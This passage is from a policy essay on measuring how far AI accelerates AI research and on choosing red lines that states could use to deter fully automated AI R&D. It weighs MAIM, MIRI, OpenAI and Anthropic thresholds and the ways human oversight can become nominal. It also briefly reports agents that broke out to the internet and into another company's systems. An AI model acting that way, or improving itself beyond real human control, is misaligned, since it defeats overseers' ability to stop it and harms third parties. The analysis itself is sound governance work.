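If METR's central estimates are right, progress has become twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. (This 1.8 is unrelated to the 1.8 in METR's pilot experiment.) AI must then have accelerated at least 44% of the original work, meaning the work as Anthropic did it before October 2025. The table shows how much laboratories with the same overall speedup could differ.

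| How much faster AI makes its part of the work | Share of the original work that AI has accelerated | Share of today's research time that goes to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| It does the work instantly | 44% | 100% |
| 10 times | 49% | 91% |
| 4 times | 59% | 73% |
| 2 times | 89% | 20% |
| 1.8 times | 100% | None |

In the top row, AI has fully taken over nearly half the work and does not help with the rest. In the bottom row, AI has not fully taken over any of the work, but it makes people 1.8 times as fast at all of it. Neither row shows how soon AI could do the remaining work. The next model might take over all of it, or AI might remain unable for a decade to make one judgement that every project needs.

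The uncertainty in METR's speedup estimate also makes the share of work that AI has accelerated uncertain. A speedup of 1.1 requires AI to have accelerated at least 9% of the work, and a speedup of 2.9 requires at least 66%. These minimums assume that more work on one task can't make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour could become 1.8 times as fast by automating 21% of its tasks.

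The calculation also treats the pace at which models improve as the pace of research, though models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. Cotra separates these two causes. Growth in training compute has not accelerated, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase in the pace of improvement. If algorithms and compute had previously contributed equally, progress from algorithms would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for an increase of two to three times.

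Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and can partly replace each other. Under that assumption, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to the 12 times that staff report informally.

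If researchers' labour has become ten times as productive, Amdahl's law implies that AI has accelerated at least 90% of their work. The 44% covers research as a whole, including the wait for experiments, whereas the 90% covers only the part that people used to do. When the pace of research doubles, AI may therefore have accelerated far more than half of researchers' work. But Cotra's figure depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which nobody has measured well. If researchers' own tasks can partly substitute for one another, with the same elasticity of 0.61, the 90% falls to 59%.

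Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that full automation is considerably nearer than he had thought, but finds only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. If computing power were a very tight bottleneck, more labour could not have doubled the pace of progress while computing grew no faster than before. The doubling is therefore evidence against a very tight bottleneck, though Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing could slow progress later. This argument assumes that AI caused the acceleration. If reasoning training caused it instead, the doubling is little evidence of whether labour can replace chips. It would suggest that each unit of research effort had become more productive, which Davidson also counts as evidence for an explosion, though weaker.

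### Data that would settle more

A company could record how much time still goes to work that AI does not accelerate, which differs greatly between laboratories with the same overall speedup (see the last column of the table). It would also have to record what the work is waiting for. Two laboratories could report the same share of AI-written code but gain very different amounts from removing people from the process. Suppose each takes 30 days to get an improvement from an idea into the main model. If AI works on it for three of those days, people for seven and the chips for 20, removing the people makes the process at most 1.3 times as fast. If people account for 20 days and the chips for seven, removing the people makes it up to three times as fast.

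Other records would help with questions that the existing indicators leave open:

| What a laboratory could record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Which improvements AI proposed, tested and adopted without help, and how much each one was worth | Whether AI makes the important advances or only the numerous ones |
| How often people overrule AI's choice of experiment, and how often they turn out to be right | Whether human judgement still adds anything |
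| What happens when AI runs one research area alone for a month, compared with a similar area that keeps its people | How close the remaining human tasks are to automation |
| The pace of algorithmic progress, separate from growth in computing power | Whether research itself is accelerating |

The value of each improvement matters because counting improvements can mislead as badly as counting lines of code. If AI produced 90 of a laboratory's 100 improvements in a year, but the 10 that people made brought four fifths of the gain, AI would account for only a fifth of the progress.

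Leaving one research area to AI for a month would be the most direct of these measurements of how far a laboratory is from full automation, and the only one that doesn't require somebody to guess what would happen without people. A company would lose little if the area were small. The result could still be too optimistic, because the AI might rely on ideas and plans that people had left behind. A longer trial would be more convincing.

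Companies will be reluctant to publish such data. Anthropic treated details of its bottlenecks as too sensitive to release, and a record of what holds up each project would contain those details. Giving a government or an inspector confidential access would avoid helping competitors, and a legislature could demand that access. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report.

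## How to choose a threshold that states could act on

Even complete data on a laboratory would not tell a foreign government when to act. The government would have to decide in advance which development justifies a demand for inspections, a sanction or an act of sabotage, and let its rivals know. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) takes three conditions for such a red line from the study of military deterrence. A rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, other states must be able to see the crossing, and they must be able to explain the line clearly beforehand. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether.)

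If a state wrongly concludes that a project has crossed the threshold, it might sabotage harmless work and start a needless conflict. If it fails to notice a real crossing, it may learn of the danger too late to respond.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is too vague to serve as a red line. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list the different ways people use it. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback in which AI's abilities help improve AI, so by their definition it has already begun. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. If a treaty banned recursive self-improvement without defining it, AI development would already violate the treaty under the broad definition but might never do so under Lambert's.

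### Six candidates

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at an intelligence recursion, which they define as AI research in which no step waits for a person. In a later post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks added a scale, giving the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Scale matters because Karpathy's agent also ran for two days without help, but it was working on a toy model, and no government would sabotage a data centre over that.

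Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" to mean that AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people. This depends only on ability, so even then people might still have the jobs because of regulation or because companies are slow to change. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, also define recursive self-improvement by ability, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold for AI that could do the whole job of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

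Cunningham and colleagues focus on whether acceleration sustains itself, and Burtsev's reproduction number is a test of the same thing. A laboratory could pass either test with people still working there.

Other thresholds use a speedup factor. OpenAI's is five and Anthropic's is two.

Chan and colleagues urge countries to clarify whether and how they would deter "scale-ups of automated AI R&D". A scale-up could be defined by the share of a company's computing power that goes to automated research, though Chan and colleagues do not propose a figure.

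The remaining candidate for a threshold is based on human permission. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the statement requires assistance as well as approval, a person would not satisfy it by signing off on work that AI had done alone. Unlike any company's policy, the statement has signatories from both China and the West, but they did not speak for their governments.

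### The thresholds companies have set themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated research. OpenAI would accept either of two signs of this:

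- an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist
- an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace it can sustain for several months

A laboratory could reach that speed with people still doing some of the research, despite the reference to full automation. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

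The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the speed test would come too late, after about three years' worth of progress, which takes about seven months at five times the old pace. OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement or specify how many months "several" means. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had examined.

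The essay instead proposes halting development when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months. At the current rate, public models would go from a horizon of 27 hours to one of two months in about 13 months, counting a month as 167 working hours. If the horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of the error found in the reanalysis of METR's data, that date would move by about four months. This threshold is easy to state, and outsiders can measure it. But the horizon is measured mostly on software tasks with checkable results, and a model could cross the threshold without doing any AI research.

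Anthropic has moved from a threshold based on ability to one based on speed. In March 2025, it separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the company that built the model had trouble, a foreign government would have little chance of judging from outside whether a model could automate AI research.

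Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks later. The new threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, since Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to be about ten times as productive.

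Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents its capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. By July it had reached its ninth version, counting minor revisions. A company learns from such revisions, but a rival state could not base a threat on a threshold that the company can change whenever it likes.

Even a detailed threshold can be hard to apply. In July 2026, OpenAI agents exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into another company's systems. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not cross this threshold, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that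 the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI kept the same wording when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. Two rival governments would lack both the shared language and the public incident that the specialists in this dispute had.

### What a rival could see

Companies use their strongest AI systems internally before releasing them, so Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders noticing. Favaro and Clark add that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the chips and electricity they need have many ordinary uses. The table shows the evidence that would be available to a rival without inspection rights.

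| Threshold | What a rival could observe | What could cause a false alarm | What could hide a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step waits for a person | Very little without spies or informants, apart from changes in staffing | A small experiment that runs unattended | People who stay on for show |
| AI could do every step | Test results of released models | A model that does well on checkable tasks but has poor judgement | A stronger model that the company has not released |
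| Acceleration sustains itself | The pace of several successive models | Fast growth in computing power | Feedback only just strong enough, so that progress looks ordinary |
| Research passes a set speedup | Benchmark scores | A new training method that AI did not invent | Unreleased models |
| A large share of computing goes to automated research | The size and power use of data centres, but not what the chips are doing | Heavy use of AI agents by customers | Research spread over many sites |
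| AI builds a successor without human approval | Almost nothing without access to records | An agent that rewrites its own tools | A signature from somebody who checked nothing |

A test for self-sustaining acceleration comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it is among the slowest. Investigators could not identify such acceleration from the pace of progress alone, so they would have to use the company's internal data to estimate Burtsev's proposed reproduction number over successive development cycles. If they needed three six-month cycles, the test would take 18 months.

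Computing power is easier to see, because large data centres need a lot of land, electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph them. But from outside, a data centre full of AI systems doing research looks much like one full of AI systems answering customers' questions, so a rival could estimate how much automated research a company is able to do, but not how much it is doing.

A speedup is the easiest threshold to judge from public information, provided the company releases its best models. But even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not establish whether the company's speedup was above or below a factor of two.

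### A project with 97% of its work automated

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, of which ten were computation that AI cannot speed up. AI now does 87 of the other hours' work 100 times faster than people did. People still do the remaining three hours, nearly all of which they spend choosing which results to build on. The other 97% of the project goes ahead without them. In the last five minutes of their time, a manager who has never refused a new model reads a summary written by AI and approves this one.

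The project now takes 13.9 hours, which makes it 7.2 times as fast, and it uses 60% of the company's computing power.

| Threshold | Has the project crossed it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No step waits for a person | No | The work still waits three hours for people |
| AI could do every step | Unknown | Only a trial could show whether AI would choose results as well as the researchers do |
| Acceleration sustains itself | Not if the project stays like this | The 13 hours that AI does not speed up limit the speedup to 7.7, unless AI finds ways to reduce them |
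| Research is two or five times as fast | Yes, both | The speedup is 7.2 |
| Most computing power goes to automated research | Depends on the definition | The company could call the project AI-assisted |
| AI builds a successor without human approval | Not on paper | The manager approves every model, but the approval has never stopped anything |

Two projects that are each 97% automated can fall on opposite sides of a speed threshold if their mix of work differs. If computation had taken 50 of the original 100 hours, the project would be only 1.9 times as fast with the same three hours of human work, which is below both companies' factors.

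If AI also takes over the choice of results, so that only the manager's five minutes remain, the speedup rises to 9.1. Removing the manager would raise it to 9.2. The company could therefore avoid full automation, in the literal sense, by keeping the manager and losing less than 1% of its speed. The Beijing statement would be harder to satisfy, because the manager approves the model but does not assist in making it.

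Real oversight would slow the project much more. If the manager's team spent ten hours examining each model instead of five minutes reading about it, the speedup would fall to 4.8. A state that wants people to keep control therefore has to specify what they must do, because a company can keep people in the process with almost no loss of speed.

### Why proponents of deterrence choose full automation

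*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the intelligence recursion as a red line for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it is hard to see how either could become dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could expand so quickly that a lead of months would be enough to reach superintelligence first.

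They add that even allies of the state responsible would have reason to object, because that state might lose control of the result. A threshold based on speed alone would miss this part of the danger, since a laboratory can be fast and still have people who understand its work.

A rival could also comply with a ban on full automation without giving up AI. Its companies could still sell AI services and use AI assistants in research, benefits it would risk losing by breaking the ban. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that tying the threat to especially risky methods would encourage states to choose safer ones. They reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a red line because the term means too little to affect what a rival expects.

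These are good reasons to treat full automation as dangerous. They do not establish that a state should wait for it before acting.

### The trouble with a line at 100%

The example of the manager shows how easily a company could stay just below the line. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", after a tactic familiar from disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan, in which an aggressor advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Because AI's contribution to research grows gradually, a company could do this without planning to.

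Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by bringing down the US power grid. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts settle case by case. On this view, a state could disregard the manager's signature.

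That would deal with the most obvious evasion. But the comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everybody notices a blackout, whereas automation happens gradually and out of sight. A vague line deters best when both sides can see what has happened and are unsure only about the response. With automation, they might also disagree about what has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks between states to clarify the line and, if those fail, early and limited sabotage to signal that a rival has crossed it. The rival might instead take the sabotage for an unprovoked attack.

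A more serious objection is that full automation may be too late a threshold. In the example, research was already 7.2 times as fast at 97% automation, and full automation raised this only to 9.2 times. At 97%, a laboratory would gain more than six months every month on a rival still working at the old pace. In the models where AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, acceleration can also become self-sustaining well before AI has taken over all of them. MIRI says that the latest a state could possibly react is when automated researchers are already at work. The step from permitted software development to a decisive weapon might then be too short for anyone to detect and stop.

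David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. The 17-month calculation supports them, as long as full automation does not begin with a large jump in speed. But suppose a rival needs two months to notice, confirm and decide. A laboratory working at twice the old pace makes four months' worth of progress in that time, and one working at ten times the old pace makes 20 months' worth. An earlier threshold therefore gives the rival more time, even if its spies and officials work no faster.

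Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory could also cross the threshold without an explosion. In the version of the example where computation took half the time, automating the last human work makes research only 6% faster, so sabotaging that project would risk a war over a small gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little when the companies themselves expect it to achieve a lot. This is reasonable, because no government could know beforehand which kind of laboratory it was facing. But the same caution applies at 97% automation, because if a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion justifies a threat, it matters little whether a person still handles routine approvals.

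### Earlier lines and what they cost

States could instead draw the line at AI systems that are able to automate research, before anyone uses them for it. MIRI sees three difficulties with this. Models improve at many things together, so training one for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good the next model will be. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. A line based on abilities would therefore cover many commercial products, and companies might cross it without meaning to.

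MIRI would intervene much earlier, by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. States must be able to see when another state has crossed a threshold, and these limits meet that condition far better than the other options. However, they would delay the benefits of advanced AI as well as the dangers. They would also prevent much of the ordinary AI work that Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect, so states would probably find them harder to accept.

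Intermediate red lines would be more practical if states had better access to laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion might come too close to superintelligence to be a workable red line, and say that inspections could then help states enforce earlier ones. MIRI finds this circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections. It suggests that a state might have to threaten other targets instead, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, but expects the threatened states to resist this as blackmail.

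Governments could partly avoid this circularity by first collecting data from their own companies. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, including the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of algorithmic progress. They also suggest placing inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Two governments that had each collected such data for their own purposes could then exchange it. Neither would have to trust the other's figures completely, because each could compare them with what it saw of the other's data centres.

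A state could also respond differently to each threshold. It could ask for an explanation when a large share of a rival's new computing power has no visible customers, and insist on inspections when research appears to have doubled in speed. A false alarm at either point would cause some diplomatic irritation. The state could reserve the threat of sabotage for a large fleet of AI researchers working without effective human control, whether or not a person formally approves the results. This would fit the escalating responses that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, and would tie each threshold to a decision that the available evidence can support.

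A doubling in speed would be a better trigger for inspections than for sabotage because it can have harmless causes, such as a new training method like the one behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Inspectors could identify such a cause in a few weeks, but a government could not undo damage to a data centre.

The states would still need somebody to settle disputes. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". With a speed threshold, the pause could at least be lifted when the pace has fallen again or the safeguards have caught up. With a rule about human control, someone must judge whether the people in the laboratory could really stop the work. Where states rely on threats alone, the state making the threat would make that judgement about its rival.
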